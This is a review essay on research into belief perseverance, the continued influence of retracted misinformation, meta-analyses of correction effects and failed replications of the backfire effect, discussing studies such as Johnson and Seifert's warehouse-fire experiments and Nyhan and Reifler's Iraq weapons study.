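In the 1975 experiments, by contrast, the false score did influence how participants rated their ability when they learned only afterwards that it was false. The findings may be compatible if information can influence an estimate without ever being believed, but leads to a broader conclusion about oneself only when a person believes it for long enough to ask why she succeeded or failed and what that says about her. Both accounts would then be partly right. However, this explanation relies on comparing separate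 studies, which may have differed in other ways that affected the ability ratings.

A simpler explanation for the shift in performance estimates is that the forewarned students may have used the false score as a starting point for guessing their real one, as Cathy McFarland and her colleagues later suggested for the suicide-note experiments. Someone who does this may clearly remember the whole time that they were told the score was false.

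The causal account has weaknesses too. The 1980 finding that a prompt to explain increases perseverance came from only 40 debriefed students. If a larger experiment found that the prompt made no difference, a defender of the account could reply that people explain striking results without being asked. That may be true, but it makes the account difficult to test, because either result would fit it. A better test would be to stop people from forming an explanation before the debriefing and see whether the belief then disappears.

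Siebert and Siebert provide some evidence on what happens when people are not asked to write an explanation. They gave 366 people, most of them recruited online in Britain, two case files and a summary of an invented study showing that risk-takers make better firefighters. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average opinion rose from 4.26 to 5.55, then fell only to 5.10 when the researchers revealed that the study had never taken place. About 65% of the false study's influence survived, a larger share than among the students in 1980 who had written nothing. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the false evidence was stronger in the later experiment, where it included what looked like real research. But perseverance on this topic clearly does not require a written explanation.

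The firefighter study is also difficult for the denial account to explain. The students made their estimates minutes after a detailed debriefing that ended with a request to disregard the files, and when questioned they said the relationship still seemed right to them. It seems more likely that they had reasons for their belief than that they had momentarily lost track of the correction. But they gave this explanation afterwards, and may have thought of the reasons only when the researchers asked.

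Writing an explanation could also increase perseverance if the denial account is right, because a student who writes a page about brave firefighters rehearses the original claim and will recall it more easily than the brief note that cancelled it. Davies's finding that self-written explanations preserve more belief than better ready-made ones also fits the denial account. The causal account better explains the results for students in the first experiment who only restated the files. They also rehearsed the claim, but their beliefs persisted less than those of students who gave general reasons. A larger experiment, in which the researchers assigned students either to give reasons or to restate the files, would be needed to show whether that difference is real.

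A third account holds that people keep a belief because it flatters them or because they would feel foolish giving it up. These motives may strengthen perseverance after feedback about intelligence or looks, but anonymous students had little to gain from either view of firefighters.

*Beliefs Don't Always Persevere* (Cobb, Nyhan and Reifler, 2013) reports three experiments on politics with a result that none of these accounts predicts. Earlier research had shown that negative information about a politician continues to harm the politician's reputation after it is discredited. When Cobb and colleagues discredited positive information instead, they found a "punishment effect", which they describe as inconsistent with the earlier work on perseverance. Leftover explanations and forgotten denials should both have preserved some of the good impression. The experiments don't rule out those processes,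 since something else may have outweighed them, but they do show that discredited evidence doesn't always leave an impression in its own favour.

### Explaining the opposite

If a one-sided explanation sustains the belief, explaining the other side should weaken it. Anderson and colleagues ended their 1980 article by proposing two ways to do this, and Anderson tested both in 1982 and found that they reduced perseverance. As Siebert and Siebert describe the methods, in counter-explanation people learn that the evidence was false and then write down why the opposite might be true. In what Anderson called inoculation, they explain both possibilities before seeing any evidence, so that they discover how easily they could account for either.

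Siebert and Siebert compared counter-explanation with two other remedies, again using the firefighters. After the retraction, one group was given an example and wrote at least three arguments that cautious firefighters do better. Another group read three such arguments written by the researchers. A third read a warning about belief perseverance, with an illustration of how it works. A control group filled in an unrelated questionnaire.

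In a second study, *Enhancing misinformation correction* (Siebert and Siebert, 2024) used a fabricated blog article claiming that companies with remote workers are more productive. Among all 876 participants, the average opinion rose from 4.08 to 4.82 and fell to 4.62 after the retraction, so about 73% of the article's influence remained. The researchers then tested the warning, the ready-made arguments, and both together.

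The table shows how far the average opinion remained from its starting point after each remedy, in points on the seven-point scale. A negative figure means the average ended below where it began.

| After the retraction, participants ... | Firefighters | Remote work |
|---|---|---|
| filled in an unrelated questionnaire | 1.19 | 1.41 |
| wrote arguments for the opposite | 0.78 | not tested |
| read a warning about belief perseverance | 0.76 | 0.84 |
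| read arguments against the claim | −0.12 | 0.49 |
| read the warning and then the arguments | not tested | 0.11 |

These figures include only people who had moved towards the false claim and stayed there after the retraction (251 in the firefighter study and 364 in the other), so the top row does not estimate perseverance in people generally. The comparison between rows is still fair because the researchers took these measurements before the remedies began and assigned the remedies at random.

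Writing arguments for the opposite side removed about a third of the remaining influence, which seems to support the causal account. But the warning about belief perseverance worked just as well in the firefighter study, and it gave people no reason to think that caution helps a firefighter. Both remedies began by repeating that the study was invented, a reminder the control group did not receive. On the denial account, this reminder should help because it brings the denial back to mind just before people give their opinion. Some of the benefit of writing opposing arguments may therefore have come from the reminder. The warning also told people that the invented study should not influence them, which may have led them to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

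Another problem with inferring the cause from the remedy is that explaining an outcome makes it seem likelier even to people who have seen no evidence for it, as the 1977 experiments found. Writing three arguments that cautious people make better firefighters would probably move anyone towards that view, including someone who had never heard of the invented study. Counter-explanation can therefore bring the average opinion closer to its starting point without removing whatever was keeping it away.

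The ready-made arguments worked far better than the warning or the self-written arguments. They brought opinions about firefighters back to the starting point, or very slightly past it. But they were also rebutting evidence, since they gave people reasons to believe the opposite. In the remote-work study they came from real surveys and research, with links to the sources, so a reasonable person would have given them weight whether or not she had read the fake article. Ready-made arguments are a good way to correct a false impression, but their success does little to explain why the impression had lasted.

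Reading arguments worked better than writing them, which is surprising because Davies had found that explanations people write themselves influence their beliefs more. Reading may have worked better partly because people struggle to think of arguments for the other side once they have settled on an explanation, as Davies's third experiment suggested. They may also take this difficulty as a sign that the other side's case is weak.

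The article *Belief Perseverance* reports two experiments in which people listed reasons for an outcome. In the first, they explained the outcome they had been told about. Those who listed many reasons rated it as less likely after the debriefing than those who listed only a few, and showed no perseverance. In the second, people explained an alternative outcome, and those who listed many reasons showed more perseverance than those who listed few or had no such task. If only the number of reasons mattered, both results should have gone the other way. The article attributes them to how easy or difficult the reasons were to produce. Someone who wants a friend to reconsider a discredited belief would therefore do better to ask for one or two reasons on the other side than for a long list.

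## Retracted reports: how much influence remains, study by study and pooled

The details of a news report explain one another, so readers find it hard to discard a false one. If a report says that a fire broke out beside cans of paint, the paint explains the thick smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. Retracting the claim about the paint leaves these unexplained. Most research on the continued influence effect uses stories of this kind, and the best known is about a fire in a stationery warehouse.

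### The closet that was empty

Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert of the University of Michigan adapted the story from an experiment by Wilkes and Leatherbarrow (1988). They described versions of their experiment in two conference papers. Later researchers treat Johnson and Seifert's 1994 article, which reports five experiments, as the founding study.

Participants read 13 short messages about a warehouse fire in a booklet, one to a page, and could not turn back. The fire captain suspects a short circuit in the wiring of a closet, and a police investigator then passes on reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders. Further messages describe oily smoke, intense heat, several explosions, and two firefighters who went to hospital after breathing toxic fumes. The investigator then writes that the closet had actually been empty.

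After reading, participants wrote down what they remembered and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. They then answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. A scorer who did not know which version each person had read counted the answers that fitted the retracted story. These included answers that mentioned paint, gas or carelessness, or that mentioned the closet without noting it was empty. The last two questions asked whether participants had noticed any correction.

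Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students one of three versions of the booklet. One group, the never-exposed baseline, read nothing about paint or gas because the investigator's first message said the closet was empty. These students still gave an average of 1.3 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas story, since explosions and a suspect closet can suggest something similar on their own. Students who read about the paint and learned several messages later that the closet was empty averaged 3.5 such answers, a persistence effect of 2.2, even though all of them remembered the retraction.

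A third group read the retraction in the next message and gave 4.0 such answers, no fewer than the group that read it later. These students learned that the closet was empty before reading about any smoke or explosions, so they could not yet have used the paint to explain them. They must have made that connection later, while reading on or answering the questions. The continued influence in this group is therefore hard to explain as a failure to revise earlier conclusions.

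Everyone in this experiment who read about the paint also read the retraction, so the experiment cannot show how much the retraction helped. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, describe a fuller design, in which one group reads the false cause and its correction, another reads only the false cause, and a third never reads it. Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, came close to this design with 61 students. Those who read about the paint and never saw a retraction gave an average of 3.88 answers consistent with it, and those who saw the retraction gave 3.40. A third group, who learned from the start that the closet was empty but also that a shop across the street sold oil paint and gas cylinders, gave 1.13.

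The retraction lowered the count by 0.48, which was not statistically significant, and left it 2.27 above the third group. About 83% of the false report's influence remained. People in the third group hardly ever used paint and gas to explain the fire, though 80% of them could say what the shop sold, so having paint and gas in mind is not enough to produce this influence.

These figures measure how people reason, which is not quite the same as what they believe. When the researchers asked directly what was responsible for the fire, only 13.1% of all the students named the paint and gas, though many more mentioned them when explaining something else. But the direct question is a weak test of belief here. The messages suggested a short circuit as the cause, so even a student who fully believed the paint was there could reasonably have answered "faulty wiring".

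### Giving readers another cause

In their next experiment, with 81 students, Johnson and Seifert tested whether a retraction works better when it comes with an alternative explanation for the fire. Some students also read a message saying that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and several emptied steel drums in the storage hall. The table shows the average number of answers of each kind, and of direct mentions of paint or gas that did not acknowledge the retraction.

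| What students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson | Direct mentions of paint or gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then the retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 | 3.71 |
| Paint and gas, then the retraction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 4.00 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson, and never any paint or gas | 2.10 | 4.33 | 0.29 |

The retraction alone again had almost no effect. Adding signs of arson lowered the average to 2.60, not far above the average for students who had heard only about arson. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people go on using a retracted cause when they have no other way to make sense of the story. This result underlies the common advice that a correction should include what did happen as well as what did not.

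The advice is sound, but the experiment is less informative about why people keep using a retracted cause. Petrol-soaked rags are rebutting evidence, and they give participants another answer to questions about the fumes. Part of the fall from 4.14 to 2.60 may therefore have come more from having a new answer than from giving up the old one. The last column supports this interpretation, because students who had a substitute cause still mentioned paint or gas 3.25 times without noting that the report was false. However, some of those mentions came from their written summaries of the messages, where they might only have been listing what they had read.

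### A replication in French

In the first experiment of the 1994 article, readers who saw the paint message and its retraction referred to the paint more often than readers who never saw the message. The difference was 1.52 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) found no clearly successful attempt to reproduce this result with the original text.

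In 2019 Connor Desai and Reimers ran the warehouse story on the web and found that corrected readers and a control group referred to the paint equally often. But the control group had read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas was empty, so they saw the claim and its denial together. This may have influenced them too, since an immediate retraction in the 1992 experiment left as much influence as a late one. The equal scores could mean that both groups picked up the idea of paint from the text, as Connor Desai and Reimers thought, or that the retraction worked perfectly and everyone was guessing, which Laurent and colleagues consider a serious possibility. A comparison with people who had never read about paint would have shown which explanation was right.

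Laurent and colleagues compared people who had read a false report and its retraction with people who had never read the report. They translated the text into French, recruited participants through posters and social networks, and ran the experiment online. Each of six questions had four possible answers, one of which fitted the retracted report, and participants divided ten points among the four according to how plausible they found them. Eight people were excluded because their points did not add up to ten, which left 44. The 21 who had read the report and its retraction gave an average of 21.7 of their 60 points to the answers that fitted the report. The 23 who had never read it gave 15.8, close to the 15 that an even split would give.

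The difference is 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the original, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 1.29. This supports the existence of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain. Laurent and colleagues planned their sample around the original figure, which called for only eight people in each group. They write that the final sample gave them an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.397, but by the standard calculation that would take about 100 people in each group. With 44 people in all, they would have an 80% chance only if the effect were nearly 0.9. The smaller result may also reflect the switch from open questions to multiple-choice ones, which showed people the other explanations when they might not have thought of them.

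### An outdated model or a forgotten retraction

The two main accounts of the effect differ on when the failure happens. In the model-updating account, it happens when people read the retraction. Their mental model of the event uses the paint to explain the explosions, and removing the paint would leave a gap, so they update the model only partly or not at all. In the retrieval-failure account, it happens when people answer the questions. Both the false report and the retraction are in memory, but a question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, while recalling the retraction takes effort. The first account has much in common with the causal explanations that Anderson, Lepper and Ross proposed, and the second with the idea, tested by Wegner and his colleagues, that people fail to recall a denial.

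Most of the classic findings fit both the mental-model account and the retrieval account. A substitute cause fills the gap in the model, but it is also another memory that can compete with the memory of the paint. The students' good memory for the retraction is compatible with the retrieval account because the researchers asked them whether anything had been corrected, which is a stronger reminder than a question about toxic fumes. *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that a detailed warning about the effect, given before people read anything, weakened it without removing it. Such a warning could help people revise their model as they read or prompt them to search their memory later.

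Brain imaging has not settled which explanation is right either. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, describe two studies that used the same method. The first found unusual activity in regions that help combine information while people read retractions, but nothing unusual when they answered questions. The follow-up found no such difference during reading and pointed to a failure of retrieval.

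Sanderson and colleagues tested the model-updating account behaviourally. People tend to divide experience into episodes when their surroundings change, and have more trouble recalling what came before the change. Those who read a false report in one room and its retraction in another should therefore find it harder to connect the two and, on the model-updating account, rely more on the report. In the first experiment, 110 students either stayed in one room or moved between two differently furnished ones. On a scale from 0 to 10, reliance on the false report averaged 4.00 among those who stayed and 3.57 among those who moved. In the second experiment, 100 participants used virtual reality to play a detective who finds evidence against a burgled family's son and then learns that he was out of town. Reliance averaged 4.24 among those who read everything at the crime scene and 3.43 among those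 who read the retraction at the police station.

Both differences are in the opposite direction to the prediction. A change of scene may have made the retraction more distinctive and so easier to recall, as the retrieval account suggests. But the evidence is weak, because the results of the second experiment were only about twice as likely if the change of scene mattered as if it did not. Neither experiment included people who never read the false report, so the experiments can compare one condition with another but do not measure a persistence effect. Sanderson and colleagues compared the scores with zero, though they granted that zero may be the wrong baseline. It almost certainly is, because one item asked whether the rules for flying in bad weather need a review, and plenty of people would agree to some extent without having read about an emergency landing.

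The most direct test so far favours the model-updating account. Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026), in *The continued influence effect and situation models*, had 435 people read about a waterworks that shut down after large numbers of fish died. One source blamed a company for dumping chemicals, and another later withdrew the accusation. Each source was either a trustworthy journalist or an unreliable blogger. Half the participants were told which just before reading the source's statement. The other half were told after reading the statement and answering questions about it, but before the final test.

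Among participants who knew the sources from the start, the accusation had more lasting influence when it came from a credible accuser rather than a blogger, and less when the retraction came from a credible source. Among those who learned about the sources late, neither made a detectable difference. If the damage happened when people recalled the story, knowing by then that a blogger made the accusation should have helped both groups. Right after the retraction, Hey and colleagues also asked participants how they understood the story, and these answers predicted how far they still agreed with the accusation at the end (a correlation of 0.57).

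That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both measures record agreement with the accusation, and people tend to answer similar questions similarly. The early questions may also have led participants to commit to a view before they learned who the sources were. Participants' earlier understanding did not fully account for the effect of a credible retraction, so part of that effect may arise later. The timing result is harder to explain away, and it is good evidence that much of the effect arises while people are reading.

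Research on reputations also fits the idea that a false detail lasts because of its place in a story. *Did he or didn't he?* (2025) describes mixed results on whether a retracted accusation still harms someone's image. One explanation is that experiments on impressions usually list unrelated things a person has done, so the false item does not help explain the others. If so, the warehouse fire story provides favourable conditions for continued influence, and we should expect a retracted claim to have less influence when it explained nothing else.

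Memory probably contributes as well. In *The Influence of Age on the Effectiveness of Misinformation Retractions* (2026), age made no significant difference to how well retractions worked among 259 people aged 21 to 79 tested online, once the analysis accounted for how well they had taken in the material. But among 143 people aged 56 to 92 tested in person, retractions worked less well for the oldest. Both explanations could easily apply to the same reader.

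### Two averages that seem to disagree

Two meta-analyses of similar size give very different estimates of how much of a false claim's influence remains after it is corrected. *Debunking* (Chan and colleagues, 2017) pooled 52 samples with 6,878 people and estimated the persistence effect at between 0.75 and 1.06 standard deviations. *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2019) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 people and reported a correlation of −.05, which was only just significant (p = .045). The minus sign means that corrections did not fully remove the false claim's effect.

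The two estimates differ partly because they use different units. A correlation of .05 corresponds to about 0.10 standard deviations when the two groups are equal in size, so the 2017 estimate is still seven to ten times larger. If the persistence effect is 0.75 standard deviations, about 77% of corrected people believe the claim more strongly than the average person who never saw it. If the effect is 0.10, about 54% do, compared with 50% if there were no persistence.

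The strength of the original false claims may account for much of this. In the 2017 meta-analysis, those claims had moved people by between 2.41 and 3.08 standard deviations, so practically everyone who read them ended up more convinced than the average person who had not. Effects that large are possible when an experimenter invents both the topic and the evidence, because participants have no other information. Between 24% and 44% of the initial influence remained after correction, depending on which ends of the two ranges we compare. If a false claim about a familiar subject moved belief by only 0.3 standard deviations and a third of that survived, the persistence effect would be just 0.10, even though people had given up a similar proportion. A persistence effect in standard deviations therefore doesn't show whether people gave up most of a strong belief or never held much of one.

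Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, fit the audience's outlook, and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well after a delay, or when the false claim had come from a credible source or had appeared several times. A correction that supplies a good substitute for the false claim can return belief to its baseline or lower, so averaging such corrections with bare retractions gives a small effect that doesn't represent either kind. Chan and colleagues found more persistence when people had come up with their own reasons for the false claim, so including experiments that ask for reasons would raise the average.

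Publication bias may have inflated the larger estimate. Chan and Albarracin say the earlier meta-analysis included too few reports of weak persistence, a pattern they later found in research on science as well.

Laurent and colleagues overstate how typical their result is when they cite Walter and Tukachinsky to say that it resembles what is usual in the literature. Their estimate of 0.69 is close to the 2017 range and about seven times the later average, though its confidence interval is wide enough to be compatible with both.

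### The near-zero average for science

The third large meta-analysis, which is disputed, covers false claims about science. In it, Chan and Albarracin averaged correction effects with persistence effects whose signs they had reversed. Butler and colleagues recorded in an early draft of their critique that the original 2023 version used 74 studies and 205 effects and gave an average of 0.19. Chan and Albarracin then found coding errors. The updated data, with 75 studies and 245 effects, gave an average of 0.11, and neither average differs reliably from zero.

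Joe Simmons, one of three behavioural scientists who write the blog Data Colada, illustrated the difficulty using the example of a diet in *Meaningless Means #4* (Simmons, 2025). Someone hopes to lose ten pounds but loses five, so the diet achieved five pounds of weight loss and fell five pounds short. It would be a mistake to average plus five and minus five and conclude that the diet had no effect.

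Simmons reanalysed the updated data, separating correction effects from persistence effects. The average correction effect was 0.48, and the average persistence effect, with its sign reversed, was −0.39. Both were clearly different from zero. Chan and Albarracin reported a lower correction effect, 0.39, because their statistical model treats effects as independent, whereas Simmons's allows for several effects from the same study.

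Simmons also noticed that the combined average is above zero because the data contain more positive correction effects than negative persistence effects. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been about 0.05. The combined average therefore depends partly on which question researchers studied. If more of them had measured persistence, it could have been negative even if people responded to corrections in the same way.

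Simmons calculated the separate figures but warns readers not to cite them as estimates. The experiments differ so much in their claims, corrections and questions that an average within either group has no clear meaning, and some of the individual effects may be invalid. Simmons recommends reading the studies one at a time instead. The same warning applies to the averages from 2017 and 2019.

Chan and Albarracin defend their score mainly by arguing that every meta-analysis combines unlike things, and they compare it to pooling different treatments for depression. But an average across treatments is still an average improvement. Their score is closer to averaging how much patients improved with how ill they remained, after putting a minus sign in front of the second number. They considered alternatives, such as dividing one effect by the other, but rejected them because most experiments report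 only one of the two.

They also say that debunking means showing a misconception to be false, not just lowering belief in it. By that definition, it is fair to say that corrections of science claims do not fully succeed, but the persistence effect alone establishes this.

The word "debunking" has also caused confusion because its meaning changed between articles. In the 2017 meta-analysis, the "debunking" effect of 1.14 to 1.33 was the effect of correction alone, while in the 2023 article the word meant the combined score, which was 0.11. Butler and colleagues quote the 2023 article as saying that the effect for science was smaller than in any other area, including politics and health, but 0.11 and 1.14 measure different things. The comparable figures are the correction effects, 0.39 and 1.14. They still suggest that corrections did much less in the science experiments, perhaps because the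 original claims had moved people less.

The two sides also count different numbers of papers as misreading the result, partly because of this word. Chan and Albarracin reject several of the alleged misreadings because they say the papers were describing the debunking effect, not the correction effect. Most readers would not know the difference. Even a 2025 paper that Albarracin co-wrote says the effect of the correction failed to reach statistical significance, and Chan and Albarracin's own list marks that paper as presenting corrections as ineffective.

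Chan and Albarracin's best argument for combining the correction and persistence scores concerns publication bias. Meta-analysts look for this bias by plotting each study's result against its precision. Small studies give erratic results, so if researchers publish everything, these results should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. The plots for correction and for persistence were both lopsided. The plot for the combined score was more symmetrical, and Chan and Albarracin took this as a sign that the combined score was more trustworthy.

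The symmetry is not very reassuring, because two collections skewed in opposite directions will look balanced when combined, even though both are missing studies. The combined score can't show what either average would have been with those studies included.

### What the figures allow us to say about size

The table puts the estimates side by side in standard deviations.

| Source | False claims about | Correction effect | Persistence effect |
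|---|---|---|---|
| *Debunking* | Various subjects | 1.14 to 1.33 | 0.75 to 1.06 |
| Walter and Tukachinsky | Various subjects | Not estimated | About 0.10 |
| Chan and Albarracin | Science | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Simmons, from the same data | Science | 0.48 | 0.39 |

All four rows show effects in the same direction, though the second only narrowly. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, likewise concludes that debunking generally reduces false beliefs without eliminating them. The persistence effects range from 0.10 to 1.06, so no single value should be treated as the size of the effect.

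The proportion of a false claim's influence that survives correction is a more natural measure, because it accounts for how strong that influence was at first, but it also varies between studies. Taken at face value, the separate averages for science imply that a little under half of the influence remains after correction, although the two averages come largely from different experiments. In Siebert and Siebert's experiments with invented research, about two-thirds to three-quarters remained. In the warehouse fire experiment, a retraction alone left about 83% of the effect on people's reasoning, while adding a substitute cause brought their answers close to those of students who had never heard of the paint.

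Some of this spread comes from how researchers measured influence. In the warehouse experiments, they counted every explanation that drew on the paint, whereas in many of the other studies they asked people how much they agreed with a claim. Much of the rest depends on whether people needed the false detail to make sense of the story and whether the correction offered a replacement for it.

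## Do corrections make false beliefs stronger? Survey experiments and failed replications

The meta-analyses agree that corrections lower belief on average, even if some of the false claim's influence remains. But an average can hide a group of people who believe a false claim more after a correction, and for about a decade many researchers thought such a group existed. The idea came mainly from Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010), which found that American conservatives believed two false claims more after reading a correction and called this a backfire effect. Psychologists already knew that false beliefs are hard to correct, as Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out. The new and more alarming claim was that publishing a correction could be worse than doing nothing.

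Some psychologists soon treated this as settled. In 2017, *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* described perhaps the most pervasive backfire effect as the one that occurs when a correction challenges people's worldview. The paper cited people's resistance to such corrections as a reason to look for ways to protect them before they encounter a false claim.

### The Iraq weapons question

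Nyhan and Reifler wanted to test corrections as people usually encounter them, inside a news story that also quotes a politician. In autumn 2005, 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the American Midwest read a mock Associated Press article about a campaign speech. In the speech, President Bush spoke of the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. Some randomly chosen students read a version that also described a CIA report, which concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of illicit weapons and no programme to make them when the United States invaded in 2003.

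Everyone then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed with a statement that Iraq had an active weapons programme and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but that Saddam hid or destroyed the weapons right before American forces arrived. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who had read the correction agreed, compared with 32% of those who had not. Among the other 97 students, the figures were 13% and 22% respectively.

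Those percentages fit only two ways of dividing the 33 conservatives. Either 6 of 19 uncorrected conservatives and 9 of 14 corrected ones agreed, or 7 of 22 and 7 of 11 did. Either way, the backfire amounts to about four extra people. If the correction had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in this direction between 6% and 9% of the time. Nyhan and Reifler's main analysis, which used the whole five-point scale and all 130 students, is stronger evidence. It found a statistically significant rise in belief among those to the right of centre.

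In spring 2006 they ran more experiments with 197 students, attributing the articles to either the *New York Times* or Fox News.

| False claim | Group expected to resist | Agreement without and with the correction | Result in that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons but hid or destroyed them (2005) | 33 conservatives | 32% and 64% | Backfire |
| Iraq had the weapons (2006, simpler wording) | Conservatives | No percentages given | Belief fell |
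| Bush's tax cuts increased government revenue | 60 conservatives | 36% and 67% | Backfire |
| Bush banned stem cell research | Liberals | No percentages given | No reliable change |

A fifth test, mentioned in a footnote, used a claim from Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* and gave no significant results. Backfire therefore appeared in two of the five tests. Of those two results, the one on tax cuts is less likely to be due to chance because it comes from nearly twice as many conservatives.

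After failing to replicate the weapons result, Nyhan and Reifler looked at students who had named Iraq as the country's most important problem. There were only 34, and eight of them were right of centre. The correction did not work for the most conservative of these students, but the estimated rise in their belief was not statistically significant. Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020), in *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, count this as a backfire, although Nyhan and Reifler did not report it as one.

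They thought this happened because people argue with unwelcome information. A supporter of the war who reads that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction may think of so many replies that she ends up with more reasons for her view than she had before. They doubted that distrust of the press could explain the result, since someone who distrusts a newspaper should ignore its correction rather than move away from it. Changing the news outlet named at the top of the article also made no detectable difference in 2006.

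The wording is another possible explanation. The 2005 statement combined several claims and ended with Saddam hiding or destroying the weapons. The correction also said that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his known chemical stockpiles, so a student might have agreed with the statement because part of it sounded right. For 2006 Nyhan and Reifler removed the references to destruction from both the correction and the statement, and the backfire disappeared. Wording can't be the whole explanation, because students who were not conservative read the same words in 2005 and agreed less often. But a conservative who wanted to reconcile the news with support for the war could have done so by agreeing with the longer statement. Nyhan and Reifler suggested that the simpler wording might have left less room for argument, or that conservatives had come to care less about the weapons by 2006.

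### Fifty-two issues and ten thousand people

Wood and Porter (2016) looked for the backfire effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, published in a journal in 2019. In five experiments with more than 10,100 people, they tested corrections on 52 issues, choosing polarised subjects because backfire should be most likely there. None of the corrections triggered it. Flynn and Li, in a summary also called *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, add that the corrections used information from a neutral government source, and that some participants saw the false claim alone while others saw it in a longer news article. Even among people who shared the speaker's politics, corrections did not strengthen belief in the false claim.

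The weapons question was a partial exception. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Wood said that he and Porter had reproduced the backfire with a "convoluted survey item" but not with a simpler one. Nyhan and Reifler had found the same pattern between 2005 and 2006. Wood and Porter are presumably relying on the simpler question when they write that no correction triggered backfire. Porter suggested that the Iraq War might have been unusually divisive, in which case the original result could be real but tell us little about other subjects. That is possible, but a real increase in belief should also have shown up when people were asked plainly whether the weapons existed.

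Testing many issues matters as much as testing many people. If corrections had no effect on anyone, 52 tests at the usual threshold would still produce one or two significant backfires by chance. A researcher who happened to test only one of those issues would have a publishable finding. Wood and Porter's corrections came from a neutral source, so their results don't show what happens when a correction comes from a political opponent.

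Other attempts to find a backfire effect also failed. In 2015 Nyhan and Reifler had reported that correcting a myth about the flu vaccine made people who were very worried about side effects less likely to say they would get vaccinated, though it did not strengthen their belief in the myth. According to Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer, Haglin's *The limitations of the backfire effect* (2017) repeated the experiment with the same methods and questions and found no sign of backfire. The two experiments in *Processing political misinformation*, which corrected statements by Donald Trump, found none either. Swire-Thompson and her co-authors also list a 2019 study of fact-checks by Nyhan, Reifler, Wood and Porter among the failures to find the effect.

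Their review includes several studies that reported a worldview backfire, but nearly always in a subgroup, and the subgroup varied from study to study. In one study it was Republicans reading about climate change, and in another, Republicans with a strong interest in politics. A study of the rumour that American health reform would create "death panels" found it among supporters of Sarah Palin who knew a lot about politics. Each result has a plausible explanation, but researchers who can divide people by party, knowledge, interest or concern have many chances to find a group whose beliefs moved away from the correction by chance. A real effect should reappear when researchers test the same group again.

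### Can repeating a myth make it feel true?

A second version of the claim, the familiarity backfire effect, concerns memory rather than politics. People tend to believe statements they have met before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. A woman who reads in a leaflet that apricot seeds do not cure cancer may later remember the seeds and the cancer but forget the "not", and the leaflet will have made the myth more familiar. The effect would harm even readers with no stake in the matter, and perhaps more after a delay, because the details of a correction fade faster than the feeling of having heard something before.

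Repetition makes uncorrected statements more believable, but the evidence that it outweighs a correction is much weaker. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences*, the only clear demonstration of this was an unpublished study by Ian Skurnik and colleagues, who gave people a flyer of "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, readers remembered many of the myths as facts and had a more negative attitude to the vaccine. Other researchers cannot check the study because it is unpublished, but for years they advised journalists and teachers to avoid repeating a myth when correcting it.

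Sara Pluviano and colleagues published seemingly better evidence in 2017. They gave 120 people in Italy and Britain one of several kinds of vaccine information. A week later, those who had read myths alongside facts believed more strongly than a control group that vaccines cause autism and serious side effects. Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023), in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, repeated the study with 380 people in Britain, using the original materials and adding a group that read only the myths, each labelled as a myth. This format should have been the most likely to backfire, because it repeats the false claim and gives the reader almost nothing else to remember.

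No group had stronger false beliefs than the control group, either immediately afterwards or a week later. Presenting myths alongside facts reduced concern about side effects and belief in the link with autism when people answered immediately. There was also no backfire among parents of young children, among the third of participants with the strongest objections to vaccines, or on the single questions that Pluviano and colleagues had used. With about 75 people in each group, the replication could have missed a small backfire, but it should have detected effects as large as the original ones.

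Corrections might be riskier when they introduce a claim that the reader has never heard. Someone who reads that a footballer's absence "was not due to a failed drug test" may start to wonder about drugs. Psychologists tested this in three experiments with 1,156 people in total. Participants read short invented news reports, and some saw only the denial. In the first experiment, these readers were no more likely to mention the denied cause than people who had read nothing about it. In the second, with 604 people, rating scales showed no backfire even after a week.

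In the third experiment, the researchers used denials that people might distrust, such as a city spokesperson saying that a stadium had not caused a budget deficit. When participants explained the deficit or a footballer's absence in their own words, those who had read the denial mentioned the denied cause more often than those who had not. One participant wrote that since officials said it was not the sports arena, it probably was. But the denial made no difference on rating scales. Open answers may exaggerate the effect, because people who have never heard of a possible cause hardly ever mention it, so reading a denial can only increase mentions.

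Even if that result is real, it does not show that familiarity misled anyone. An official with something to hide has a motive to deny it, and an unprompted denial can be a clue that others suspect it, so someone who becomes more suspicious after such a denial may be reasoning well. This also weakens Nyhan and Reifler's case against distrust as an explanation, because a reader who thinks a source is merely unreliable should ignore it, but one who thinks it is trying to mislead her has a reason to shift her belief away from what it says.

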